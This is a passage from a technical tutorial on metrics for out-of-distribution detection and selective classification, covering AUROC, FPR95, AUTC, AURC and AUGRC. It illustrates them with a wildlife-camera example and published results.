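Detection AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds. As the threshold falls, the system accepts more known animals and more foxes. Plotting the share of known animals accepted against the share of foxes accepted gives a curve, and the AUROC is the area under it. This area equals the probability that a random known animal gets a higher confidence score than a random fox, so 0.5 means the scores carry no information and 1 means they separate the two perfectly. Joining the three points above with straight lines gives an area of 0.88. If we knew only the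 middle point, the area could be anywhere from 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 to 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98.

AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve, and it has two versions. AUPR-in treats the known animals as the positive class, so precision is the share of accepted photographs that show known animals. AUPR-out treats the foxes as positive, so precision is the share of rejected photographs that show foxes. With the same straight lines, AUPR-in is 0.96 and AUPR-out is 0.66. Random scores would give 0.80 and 0.20, the shares of known animals and foxes in the test set. If the test set had 25 foxes instead of 250, with the same spread of scores, AUROC would still be 0.88 but AUPR-out would fall to 0.19.

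The same effect appears in published results. *What Information Matters?* (Wang, Qiu and Huang, 2026) compares detectors on graphs, where each input is a node linked to others. ODIN, an older method, is close to random on two of the datasets, with an AUROC of 49.7% on Pubmed and 51.7% on Coauthor. But its AUPR is 4.8% on Pubmed and 56.4% on Coauthor, probably because OOD nodes are much rarer in Pubmed.

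FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts at one threshold, the one that accepts 95% of ID inputs. In the example this is 40%. FPR95 and AUROC can rank detectors differently. On the Cora dataset, Wang and colleagues report that the energy score, which combines a network's raw scores for all classes, has a slightly better AUROC than the maximum softmax probability (83.1% against 82.6%) but a worse FPR95 (65.2% against 62.4%).

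### Two directions for FPR95

What counts as a false positive depends on which class is positive. If foxes are the positive class, FPR95 is the share of known animals that the system rejects when it rejects 95% of foxes. The strict threshold rejects 95% of foxes and 60% of known animals, so FPR95 is 60%. With known animals as the positive class, the same confidence scores give an FPR95 of 40%.

In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) found that some papers treat OOD inputs as the positive class, some treat ID inputs as positive, and some don't state which they use. OpenOOD, a 2022 benchmark, and a paper from the same year that introduced a popular detector report different quantities under the name FPR95. The disagreement continues, since Humblot-Renaux et al. count OOD inputs as positive, while Lee and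 Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, define FPR95 as the share of OOD inputs accepted at 95% ID acceptance.

Switching the definition can reverse a ranking. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues simulated two detectors with the same AUROC of 84.7%. At 95% ID acceptance, the first accepts 46.5% of OOD inputs and the second accepts 80.1%, so the first looks far better. When each must reject 95% of OOD inputs, the first wrongly rejects 60.8% of ID inputs and the second 46.3%.

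Error rates copied from several papers into one table may not measure the same error. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues, 2026) reports an "FPR@TPR95" of 30.5% for a network with standard training on CIFAR-10, tested on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that ODIN accepted 50.9% of SVHN images when it accepted 95% of in-distribution images. Before drawing any conclusion from the gap, a reader has to check that the 30.5% is also the share of SVHN images accepted.

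A practical argument for treating ID inputs as positive is that a developer can find the threshold that accepts 95% of them without any OOD examples. The threshold that rejects 95% of OOD inputs depends on which OOD inputs the developer has, and future OOD inputs may not resemble those.

### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

AUROC and FPR95 don't depend on how common OOD inputs are. That makes them comparable between test sets, but an operator also needs to know how many foxes will end up among the accepted photographs. Let q be the share of inputs that are OOD, A the share of ID inputs that the system accepts, and F its false-acceptance rate. Then

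share of accepted inputs that are OOD = qF / [qF + (1 − q)A]

At the middle threshold, A is 0.90 and F is 0.20:

| Share of photographs showing foxes | Foxes among accepted photographs | Foxes among rejected photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5% | 14% |
| 20% | 5.3% | 67% |
| 50% | 18.2% | 89% |

Every row uses the same detector. When half the photographs show foxes, almost one in five accepted photographs must have a wrong label. When only 2% show foxes, the accepted photographs are nearly free of them, but the rejected ones include about six deer or lynx for every fox. In a season of 10,000 photographs with 2% foxes, someone would have to review 1,140 rejected photographs to find 160 foxes, and the detector would accept another 40. A stricter threshold would catch more of those 40 but add to the number of photographs to review.

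### From a good ranking to a usable threshold

AUROC uses only the order of the scores. A detector can put nearly every fox below nearly every deer and still give them almost equal scores, so a small error in the threshold has large effects. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary detectors. The first has a higher AUROC (99.0% versus 98.5%) and a better FPR95. But the second puts more distance between the scores of ID and OOD inputs, which leaves more room for a reasonable threshold.

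They propose a score that rewards such a gap, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). It assumes an OOD score between 0 and 1, where higher means less familiar. For each threshold t, let FPR(t) be the share of ID inputs scoring above t, which the system wrongly rejects, and FNR(t) the share of OOD inputs scoring at or below t, which it wrongly accepts. Then

AUTC = ½ [∫ FPR(t) dt + ∫ FNR(t) dt], with t running from 0 to 1

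A lower AUTC is better. A perfect detector has an AUTC of 0%, and random scores give 50%. The detector with the wider gap has an AUTC of 20.9%, compared with 27.1% for the one with the better AUROC.

The formula simplifies in a revealing way. For a quantity between 0 and 1, the area under the curve of "share above t" is the mean, so

AUTC = ½ [1 + (mean score of ID inputs) − (mean score of OOD inputs)]

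AUTC therefore depends only on the distance between two averages, which is 0.58 for one detector and 0.46 for the other, and not on how much the scores overlap. In another simulation by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, a detector that separates ID from OOD inputs perfectly has an AUTC of 42.7%, while one with an AUROC of only 84.7% has a better AUTC of 31.9%. The perfect detector is hard to use only because its scores are close together, and its developer could spread them out around the best threshold without changing any decision.

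The scale of the scores can also determine the result. With only two classes, an OOD score of one minus the maximum softmax probability never exceeds 0.5. Even if it separated foxes from deer and lynx as well as possible, its AUTC could not fall below 25% without rescaling. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that AUTC is sensitive to such transformations, weights both kinds of error equally, and may reward badly calibrated scores. AUTC is a useful prompt to look at the two score distributions, but it is a poor basis for ranking methods that use different scales.

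Their more persuasive recommendation is to fix one threshold before testing and keep it for every OOD dataset, since a deployed system has only one. They tried this with ODIN and a second detector, SNGP, on networks trained on CIFAR-10. They set the threshold either to accept 95% of ID inputs or to balance the two error rates on CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs from other classes:

| Detector and threshold | ID inputs rejected | Tiny ImageNet accepted | LSUN (scenes) accepted | SVHN accepted |
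|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN, 95% of ID accepted | 5.0% | 4.3% | 11.4% | 50.9% |
| ODIN, balanced on CIFAR-100 | 19.6% | 0.5% | 1.9% | 17.0% |
| SNGP, 95% of ID accepted | 5.0% | 14.1% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| SNGP, balanced on CIFAR-100 | 16.2% | 3.2% | 0.9% | 0.8% |

With the first threshold, ODIN accepts twelve times as many house numbers as images from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, even though its AUROC on the house numbers is a respectable-sounding 89.9%. A tester could have brought both error rates to 18.5% by choosing a new threshold for the house numbers, but nobody running the system would know in advance that it would receive them.

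For a system that acts continuously, the timing of the alarm also matters. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) test detectors on a program that lands a simulated spacecraft while its sensors or dynamics go wrong. They report how long each detector takes to react, and an AUROC that compares faulty and normal flights at the same time step. Without that matching, a score that drifts upwards during every flight could look like successful detection. One of their detectors sets its alarm threshold at the highest score seen on held-out normal data, a cautious rule that they did not tune for speed or for the share of faults caught. Several methods detected disturbed observations well, but delayed observations were difficult to detect.

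### Objects that never receive a score

Detection scores also require a confidence score for every unfamiliar object. An object detector, which draws boxes around the objects in an image and labels them, may not produce one. If it draws no box around a camel, the camel has no confidence score and isn't counted in AUROC or FPR95.

*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in the standard benchmark for OOD object detection, a detector trained on driving scenes drew no box above its confidence threshold in 59% of the images from one OOD collection. Published scores for that collection therefore rest on about two fifths of its images. The benchmark also counts every box drawn in an OOD image as a mistake, because these images are supposed to contain no known objects. But some of them contained people, a known class, so a correct "person" detection could count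 as an error.

The researchers removed the overlapping images and sorted the rest by similarity to the training classes. They then added scores calculated over the labelled unknown objects. Unknown recall is the share of these objects that the system finds and marks as unknown, and the normalised open-set error is the share that it labels as a known class. On images of similar objects, such as a fox for a detector trained on dogs, the methods found about 14% of the unknown objects. On the least similar images, methods based on the network's outputs found about 3%, and those based on its internal features found about 9%. AUROC and FPR95 showed no clear difference between similar and dissimilar objects.

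Detectors also mistook similar objects for known classes most often, so they are more likely to label a fox "dog" than to give that label to something stranger. Unknown recall also has a weakness, because it needs complete labels. A detector gets no credit for correctly flagging an unknown object that no annotator marked, so Montoya and colleagues recommend reporting both sets of scores.

### Gains from recognising the dataset

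Some developers use OOD examples to build the detector. For example, they may combine several scores into one, choosing the weights that best separate ID images from a sample of OOD images. They then test on other images from the same OOD dataset. A good result shows that the detector hasn't just memorised individual images, but it could still have learned to recognise that dataset rather than unfamiliar inputs in general.

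Lee and Kang measured the difference. They fitted each detector twice, both times on the same ID images. In the usual protocol, the OOD images for fitting came from the dataset that would later serve as the test. In the held-out protocol, they came from all the other OOD datasets in the benchmark. The test images were the same in both. Lee and Kang used 11 public ImageNet networks with five OOD datasets, and six architectures trained on CIFAR-100, each with three random seeds, with six OOD datasets. The average AUROCs, in per cent, were:

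| Detector | ImageNet, usual | ImageNet, held out | CIFAR-100, usual | CIFAR-100, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference with nothing fitted | 89.13 | 89.13 | 80.84 | 80.84 |
| Linear combination of 13 summary measures | 92.09 | 90.15 | 85.23 | 80.42 |
| Linear combination of all internal features | 98.91 | 91.65 | 94.51 | 74.70 |

On ImageNet, the most flexible linear detector appears to gain 9.78 points over the reference, but the gain falls to 2.52 points on an unseen dataset. On CIFAR-100, an apparent gain of 13.67 points becomes a loss of 6.14.

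Ordinary overfitting, caused by too many adjustable numbers in the detector, explains little of this. Increasing these from 13 to about 540,000, with the same 13 inputs, widened the gap between the protocols by only 1.61 points. Whether the detector's inputs showed which classes an image resembled mattered more. Lee and Kang gave one detector the distances from an image to every class in a fixed order, and another the same distances sorted by size, which hides the classes they belong to. On ImageNet, the gap was 8.33 points with the fixed order and 3.11 with the sorted distances. It was larger with the fixed order on all 17 networks. A detector with the fixed order might learn that images close to "spider web" tend to come from a dataset of textures, which doesn't help with a different dataset.

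For a linear detector, the gap has a simple geometric form. Let Δ be the displacement from the average ID image to the average image of the test's OOD dataset, measured in the detector's feature space, and let θ be the angle between Δ and the average displacement of the other OOD datasets. On the scale √2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC), a multiple of the probit scale used for accuracy earlier,

gap = ‖Δ‖ (1 − cos θ)

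If all the OOD datasets lie in the same direction from the ID data, θ is zero and a detector fitted on some of them works on the rest. The formula assumes that ID and OOD images scatter in the same way around their averages. Its predictions nevertheless had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the measured gaps on ImageNet.

The result doesn't discredit every published gain. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation dataset, which is common practice, produced no measurable gap on either benchmark, and the finding doesn't apply to detectors that never use OOD examples, such as the maximum softmax probability. The evidence also comes from two image benchmarks. But anyone who fits a more flexible detector should test it on whole datasets that weren't used to fit it.

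### Whether the accepted label is right

None of these scores measures whether the predicted labels are correct. If someone swapped the classifier's two labels, so that it output "lynx" instead of "deer" and vice versa, most of its labels would be wrong, but its confidence scores and detection AUROC of 0.88 would stay the same.

The open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve corrects this. For each threshold, it plots the share of known-class inputs that the system both accepts and labels correctly against the share of unknown-class inputs that it accepts. If 876 of the 900 known animals accepted at the middle threshold have the right label, the curve passes through 87.6% at a false-acceptance rate of 20%. With the labels swapped, it would pass through 2.4%. When the system accepts everything, the curve reaches ordinary accuracy on known classes, which is 94.1% here.

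The OSCR curve ends at the classifier's accuracy on known classes, so like accuracy, it can be high even when the classifier does poorly on rare classes. The program that always answers "deer" would again end above the real classifier. Plotting a separate curve for each class, or averaging over classes at each threshold, would help.

*Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Averly and Chao, 2023) redefines correct rejection in model-specific terms. A system should accept an input if its classifier labels it correctly and reject it otherwise. It should therefore reject all unknown-class inputs, but reject ID inputs and shifted known-class inputs only when the classifier mislabels them. The correct decision for the same photograph can differ between two classifiers.

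At the middle threshold, the running example divides as follows:

| Photographs | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Deer and lynx labelled correctly | 876 | 65 |
| Deer and lynx labelled wrongly | 24 | 35 |
| Foxes | 50 | 200 |

Conventional detection scores treat all 100 rejected deer and lynx as mistakes. In the model-specific view, only 65 are mistakes, because the system withheld wrong labels for the other 35. This view also treats the 24 wrong labels that the system accepted as errors, whereas conventional scores count them as successes.

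Averly and Chao report each part separately, at the threshold that accepts 95% of correctly labelled ID inputs. For shifted known-class inputs, they use an F1 score with correctly labelled inputs as the positives. This score can penalise sensible rejection when most labels are right. In the example, F1 is 2 × 876 / (900 + 941) = 0.952 at the middle threshold, but accepting all 1,000 known animals would raise it to 0.970. The separate acceptance rates are more informative. The system accepts 93% of the correctly labelled animals, 41% of the mislabelled ones and 20% of the foxes.

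Their experiments with ImageNet classifiers suggest that no single detection method suits every purpose. The best method for detecting unknown classes was not consistently the best for detecting misclassified inputs from known classes, where the simplest method, maximum softmax probability, often beat more elaborate ones. They also found that the better a classifier handled shifted inputs, the easier it was to detect its remaining errors on them.

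### "Unlike the training data" or "likely to be wrong"

These choices reflect a dispute about what a detector should detect. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) take the name literally and define the task as deciding whether an input came from a different distribution. They argue that some common detectors instead measure how uncertain the classifier is between its known labels, while others measure how far an input lies from the training data in the network's features, the internal numbers from which it computes its class scores. An unfamiliar input need not be unusual on either measure.

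Li and colleagues give examples of how both distance-based and uncertainty-based detectors fail. They trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to separate dogs from cats, so their features overlapped heavily, and a distance-based detector had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. Uncertainty-based detectors can also flag in-distribution inputs as unfamiliar. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs contain several objects, which makes the classifier uncertain which label to choose. When Li and colleagues compared these photographs with images from unknown classes, the AUROC of uncertainty-based detectors was only about 0.6. Across 14 ImageNet models, such detectors had an average FPR95 above 60%.

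Researchers estimated how much a better detector could achieve by training a linear classifier on labelled ID and OOD features, though no real detector has those labels. Even with the largest network they tried, which was trained on internet-scale image data, the classifier fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on a difficult set of unknown classes. They call this error irreducible, but it is a limit only for linear detectors that use those features. A more flexible detector might do somewhat better.

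Modelling the training data directly isn't enough to determine whether an input is OOD either. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input x is OOD depends on the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x), but a model of the training data provides only p(x). Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which ID data come from a normal distribution centred on 0 and OOD data from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that uses the true ID density flags values far from 0 on either side, and its AUROC is 0.86. A detector that flags only large values reaches 0.92, although it describes the ID data much worse. Choosing the second detector requires knowing which side of the ID data the OOD data lie on.

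The critique is convincing for inputs from unknown classes. Confidently labeling a dog "cat" is an error on any definition, and a classifier that never learned what distinguishes dogs has little basis for rejecting one. The critique is weaker for shifted inputs from known classes, where rejecting whatever is "from a different distribution" is often the wrong goal. Taken literally, that goal would require the wildlife system to reject all 1,250 photographs from the new sites, including 941 of deer and lynx that it labels correctly.

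Whether accepting an unfamiliar input is a mistake depends on the target, as one of the paper's examples shows. A language model trained on MultiNLI, the sentence-pair task described earlier, accepted more than 95% of the examples from a second collection, SNLI, at the usual FPR95 threshold. Li and colleagues count these as detection failures. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so if the goal is only correct answers, accepting an example is a mistake only when the model labels it wrongly.

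Li and colleagues say that a model that copes with mild shifts may be preferable for many applications to one that flags them, and they show that the two aims can conflict. In outlier exposure, developers train a classifier to be uncertain on a collection of OOD images. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, this improved detection on most of the unknown-class datasets but lowered accuracy on shifted known-class images by more than 10%. A benchmark that measured only detection would have shown mainly the improvement.

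Spratling (2023) avoids that partial view by testing classifiers on clean, corrupted, adversarial and unknown-class inputs together. The results still need to be reported separately for each input type, because a pooled score depends on the proportions of each type the tester chose.

For most classifiers that act on their own labels, "likely to be wrong" is a more useful target for rejection than "unfamiliar", because it doesn't penalize a classifier for labeling unfamiliar inputs correctly. But it makes classifiers harder to compare, because each has a different set of inputs to reject. A classifier that makes many obvious mistakes can score well at detecting them, so its accuracy has to appear beside the detection score. Sometimes, too, the user wants to detect novelty itself. An ecologist watching for the first foxes to reach a valley needs them flagged as unfamiliar, and a detector that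 mainly catches blurred photographs of deer would be of little use, even if it prevented more wrong labels.

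## Risk and coverage for systems that may decline to answer

Detection AUROC measures how well the wildlife system separates foxes from known animals, and accuracy measures how often it labels deer and lynx correctly. A ranger who acts on the labels also needs to know how many wrong ones the system fails to reject. Each of these is a silent failure, whether the animal is a lynx or a fox. Selective classification combines a classifier with a confidence score and a threshold for rejection.

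### Coverage and two kinds of risk

Of n inputs, let a be the number whose confidence score reaches the threshold, and let w be the number of those with a wrong label. Then

coverage = a / n

selective risk = w / a

generalised risk = w / n = coverage × selective risk

At the middle threshold, the system accepts 950 photographs, and 74 of them have wrong labels: 24 deer or lynx and 50 foxes. For the other two thresholds, suppose that 4 of the known animals accepted at the strict one and 41 of those accepted at the lenient one have wrong labels:

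| Threshold | Accepted | Accepted and wrong | Coverage | Selective risk | Generalised risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 412 | 16 | 33.0% | 3.9% | 1.3% |
| Middle | 950 | 74 | 76.0% | 7.8% | 5.9% |
| Lenient | 1,050 | 141 | 84.0% | 13.4% | 11.3% |
| No rejection | 1,250 | 309 | 100% | 24.7% | 24.7% |

Selective risk is the chance that a label is wrong, given that the system accepted it, so it matters to someone relying on the label of an accepted photograph. Generalised risk, a term from *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024), is the chance that the next photograph from the camera will be a silent failure, meaning that the system labels it wrongly and accepts the label. A system can reduce generalised risk to zero by rejecting everything, so the figure means little without the coverage.

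Accuracy is misleading for this system. If rejections count as wrong answers, accuracy falls from 75.3% without rejection to 876/1,250 = 70.1% at the middle threshold, even though silent failures fall from 309 to 74. No threshold can raise this accuracy, however well the confidence scores work, because rejecting a correct label lowers it and rejecting a wrong label leaves it unchanged.

### The risk-coverage curve

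A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold. In the example, the risk is 24.7% at full coverage, where the system accepts everything. It drops steeply to 7.8% as coverage falls to 76%, because most of the photographs rejected first are foxes or mislabelled animals. The curve then flattens, reaching 3.9% at 33% coverage. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) notes that random confidence scores would produce a horizontal line at the overall error rate. With perfect scores, the risk would stay at zero up to 75.3% coverage, the share of correct labels, and then rise to 24.7% at full coverage.

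The area under this curve, AURC, summarises it in one number. If R_k is the error rate among the k most confident predictions,

AURC = (1/n) Σ R_k, summed over k from 1 to n

A lower AURC is better. If confidence is random between neighbouring thresholds in the table, the wildlife system has an AURC of 0.080, compared with 0.247 for entirely random scores. Even perfect scores would give an AURC of 0.033 here, from the formula r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r), where r is the overall error rate.

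Excess-AURC subtracts that minimum, which leaves 0.046. It is meant to measure ranking quality independently of classifier accuracy, but it still partly depends on accuracy. With random confidence scores, excess-AURC is 0.095 for a classifier with 90% accuracy and 0.216 for one with 75%, although both rankings are equally useless.

Some researchers instead plot accuracy on the accepted inputs against the share of inputs rejected. This accuracy-rejection curve is the risk-coverage curve flipped horizontally and vertically, so its area is one minus AURC, or 0.92 in the example.

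AURC values from different papers may not be comparable, even on the same data. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) divides the area by the width of the range of coverages, which starts at one prediction rather than zero. Pooling the predictions from five rounds of cross-validation can also give an AURC appreciably different from the mean of the five values, according to the same study. Each round rescales its confidence scores differently, so a score of 0.9 from one round may not mean the same as 0.9 from another.

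### One test for several kinds of failure

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) argues that several research communities work on the same problem with incompatible tests. Some study errors on ID data and others study unknown classes, but most share the stated aim of catching a classifier's mistakes before they do harm. The paper's benchmark, FD-Shifts, tests every confidence score on ID inputs, shifted inputs from known classes, and inputs from unknown classes, with AURC as the main metric.

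They chose AURC over failure AUROC, the probability that a random correct prediction gets a higher confidence score than a random wrong one. In the running example, with foxes counted as errors, failure AUROC is 0.88. Detection AUROC is also 0.88, but it counts a mislabelled deer as an input to accept. Failure AUROC does not depend on how many errors there are, so methods that learn the classifier and the rejection rule together can raise it by adding errors that are easy to spot. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) calls learning the two together simultaneous learning.

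Comparing ConfidNet with Monte Carlo dropout shows the practical effect. ConfidNet is a network trained to predict how much probability a classifier gives to the true class, while Monte Carlo dropout runs a network repeatedly with random parts switched off and averages the outputs. ConfidNet's developers reported a better failure AUROC than dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Jaeger and colleagues confirmed this, but they also found that dropout made the classifier more accurate. On CIFAR-100, dropout had a lower (better) AURC of 0.067, compared with 0.073 for ConfidNet.

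None of the specialised methods in Jaeger and colleagues' benchmark beat the simple softmax baselines across the whole range of tests. The table gives results for a vision transformer, with AURC multiplied by 1,000. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training data:

| Training data and test inputs | Kind of test | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis score |
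|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, familiar cameras | ID | 86.1 | 188 |
| iWildCam, unfamiliar cameras | Shifted known classes | 70.6 | 170 |
| Lymph-node patches, unseen hospital | Shifted known classes | 62.5 | 95.1 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | Shifted known classes | 9.77 | 16.0 |
| CIFAR-10, images from CIFAR-100 | Unknown classes | 192 | 185 |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | Unknown classes | 404 | 410 |
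| House numbers, images from CIFAR-10 | Unknown classes | 52.7 | 48.8 |

The distance-based score is slightly better than the baseline on two of the three tests with unknown classes and slightly worse on the third. It is much worse on the ID test and the tests with shifted known classes. Someone who tested it only on unknown classes might well adopt it, and would then let through more errors on blurred photographs and photographs from unfamiliar cameras than with the baseline.

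For tests with unknown classes, Jaeger and colleagues remove the classifier's mistakes on ID inputs, so the score measures only how well the system rejects new classes. In the running example, removing the 59 mislabelled deer and lynx would lower selective risk at the middle threshold from 7.8% to 50/926 = 5.4%. Removing these mistakes makes sense for comparing methods on new classes, but an operator has to deal with both kinds of error.

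Rounding can also make the baseline look worse than it is. At the usual 32-bit precision, very confident softmax probabilities round to exactly 1, which erases the order among them. This happened to 82% of CIFAR-10 test images with the transformer. Switching to 64-bit precision lowered AURC from 0.0035 to 0.00095 and raised failure AUROC from 0.86 to 0.95, with no change to the classifier. Part of a newer score's apparent advantage over the baseline could therefore come from rounding.

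### Why a few confident errors dominate AURC

Two years later, Traub and colleagues, three of whom had worked on FD-Shifts, argued against the score that FD-Shifts had recommended. They objected to how the score goes from one threshold to an average over all thresholds.

Sort n predictions from most to least confident, and suppose that the one at rank t is wrong. The error has no effect on selective risk until the system accepts at least t predictions. From then on it adds 1/t, 1/(t + 1) and so on down to 1/n, because the same error is a smaller share of a larger accepted set. Its contribution to AURC is therefore

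(1/n) × (1/t + 1/(t + 1) + … + 1/n)

On a test set of 10,000 images, the most confident error adds about 14 times as much to the area under the risk-coverage curve as an error in the middle of the confidence ranking. This is because the most confident predictions are accepted at almost every threshold and make up nearly all of the accepted set when coverage is low.

Two invented systems with 20 predictions each show the consequence:

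| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks of the wrong predictions | 1, 18, 19, 20 | 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 75% |
| Failure AUROC | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.195 | 0.146 |

System A makes fewer errors and ranks them better, but its AURC is worse. Its most confident prediction is wrong, and that error accounts for 0.180 of the system's 0.195 AURC.

Traub and colleagues set out five requirements for a score that covers all thresholds:

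1. It should depend on both the classifier's accuracy and the ranking of its errors.
2. Improving either of these while the other stays fixed should improve the score.
3. The ranking part should reflect how far the order is from a perfect one, as AUROC does.
4. It should work with any confidence score, including ones that aren't probabilities.
5. It should work with measures of error other than right or wrong, such as the overlap between a predicted and a true tumour outline.

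AURC, excess-AURC and the area under the accuracy-rejection curve all fail the second and third criteria. Failure AUROC does not account for accuracy and requires every prediction to be marked either right or wrong.

### AUGRC

Their replacement is the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve, AUGRC. Each error the system accepts adds 1/n to generalised risk, however many answers it accepts in total. An error at rank t therefore adds (n − t + 1)/n² to the average over thresholds, so an error at rank 1, the most confident answer, counts about twice as much as one in the middle of the ranking. System A now has the better score, 0.065 against 0.113.

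For right-or-wrong errors, AUGRC depends only on accuracy (acc) and failure AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − failure AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½ (1 − acc)²

To see why, pick one input at random and use its confidence as the threshold, then pick another. AUGRC is the probability that the system accepts the other input and labels it wrongly. With probability (1 − acc)² both labels are wrong, and in half of those cases the other input is the more confident one. With probability acc × (1 − acc) the threshold input is right and the other is wrong, and the wrong one is more confident with probability 1 − failure AUROC. Adding the two gives the formula. (It leaves out a term of (1 − acc)/2n, which matters only for test sets as tiny as the one above.)

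The wildlife system has an AUGRC of 0.053, which means that an average of 5.3% of photographs become silent failures across all levels of coverage. Random confidence scores would give an AUGRC of 0.124, and perfect ones would give 0.031.

The formula also shows how accuracy and ranking trade off. A classifier with 90% accuracy and a failure AUROC of 0.8 has an AUGRC of 0.2 × 0.09 + 0.005 = 0.023. One with 80% accuracy and a failure AUROC of 0.9 has an AUGRC of 0.1 × 0.16 + 0.02 = 0.036. The second classifier would need a failure AUROC of 0.98 to match the first.

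#### How much the choice of score changes

Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on the six datasets of FD-Shifts. When they replaced AURC with AUGRC, the three best methods changed on five of the six datasets. Rankings from 500 resampled versions of each test set were stable under both metrics, so chance does not explain the differences.

Some of the changes in rank reflect small differences in AUGRC. On BREEDS, a set of ImageNet photographs grouped into broader classes, the softmax score with Monte Carlo dropout fell from third place to seventh. Its AUGRC was 0.00689, compared with 0.00686 for the fourth-placed method, a difference of three silent failures per 100,000 images. Another method rose from seventh to second with an AUGRC of 0.00633, which is about 8% lower than the fourth-placed method's and a more meaningful difference.

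Real classifiers compared on CIFAR-10 show the same pattern as systems A and B. DeepGamblers, which trains a classifier to hold back part of its "bet" when unsure, had both higher accuracy and a better ranking than a score based on Monte Carlo dropout, but the dropout score nevertheless had the better AURC. Only four of DeepGamblers' 446 errors were among the 27% of images it was most confident about, yet those four raised its AURC enough to reverse the order. Both methods made their most confident errors on ambiguous or mislabeled images, so AURC may depend heavily on a few annotation mistakes.

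The main result of FD-Shifts also holds with AUGRC. No method consistently beat the maximum softmax probability, although Monte Carlo dropout improved it in most tests. Dropout also still beat ConfidNet on CIFAR-100, with an AUGRC of 0.053 against 0.058.

### The case for AURC

The best argument for AURC is that confident errors deserve extra weight, because people are least likely to check them. A park that wanted to label its clearest photographs automatically and have staff look at the rest would care only about confident errors. Averaging selective risk also gives the expected error rate among accepted predictions when coverage is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%.

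Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, put AURC on a firmer statistical footing. They show that it equals an average of the errors in which each error has the weight

α = −ln(1 − G)

where G is the share of inputs with equal or lower confidence. The weights average exactly one, so AURC is the ordinary error rate with its weight redistributed towards confident predictions. They also prove that estimates from finite test sets, though generally biased, approach the true value as the sets grow. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) uses the same expression to study AURC as a loss for training classifiers.

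Zhou and colleagues cite the criticism by Traub and colleagues, but estimating AURC more accurately does not change how it weights predictions. The formula from Zhou and colleagues makes these weights easy to compare with those in AUGRC. The most confident tenth of predictions carries 33% of the total weight in AURC and 19% in AUGRC, while the least confident half carries 15% in AURC and 25% in AUGRC.

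The argument about unchecked errors also does little to explain the CIFAR-10 case. Four errors among the most confident 27% of 10,000 test images give a selective risk of about 0.15%, which few operators would notice. If confident errors are especially harmful, it would be clearer to state how much more they should count than to rely on weights that come from dividing by the size of the accepted set.

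*Empirical Optimal Risk to Quantify Model Trustworthiness for Failure Detection* (Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan, 2023) takes the opposite position from AURC's defenders and ignores low coverage. It measures the excess area only between full coverage and the point where coverage equals the classifier's accuracy, since a perfect ranking would have removed every error by then. On ImageNet, ViT had a much lower excess-AURC than ConvNext (0.025 against 0.042), but over the restricted range the two were almost equal (0.0065 and 0.0064). The drawback is that the range depends on the classifier. For a classifier with 99% accuracy, the score would include only coverage between 99% and 100%.

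AURC remains common. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) calls it a popular summary metric, and *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) uses it to compare confidence scores on CIFAR-10. AUGRC is the better default for comparing methods without a fixed threshold, because it cannot get worse when accuracy or ranking alone improves. Reporting accuracy and failure AUROC alongside it takes little extra work and shows whether a gain came from accuracy or ranking.

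An operator who knows the coverage needs neither area and can compare methods at that coverage. Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests*, compared nine confidence scores on 11 datasets by accuracy-rejection curves. For generative forests, a model built from decision trees, the score with the best average area (0.880) reached 90.5% accuracy when the system rejected 90% of inputs, while another score with a slightly lower area (0.877) reached 91.7%. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) points out that a method can have a favourable area because it does well at 50–70% coverage and still be the worse choice at 80%.

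### The cost of a rejection

A stricter threshold lets through fewer wrong labels but leaves more rejected photographs for someone to review. Let c be the cost of one rejection as a fraction of the cost of one silent failure. The total cost at a threshold is w + c × (n − a), where w is the number of silent failures and n − a is the number of rejections. For the wildlife system, this is 309 without rejection and 74 + 300c at the middle threshold. The middle threshold prevents 235 silent failures with 300 rejections, so it lowers the total cost if c is below 235/300 ≈ 0.78.

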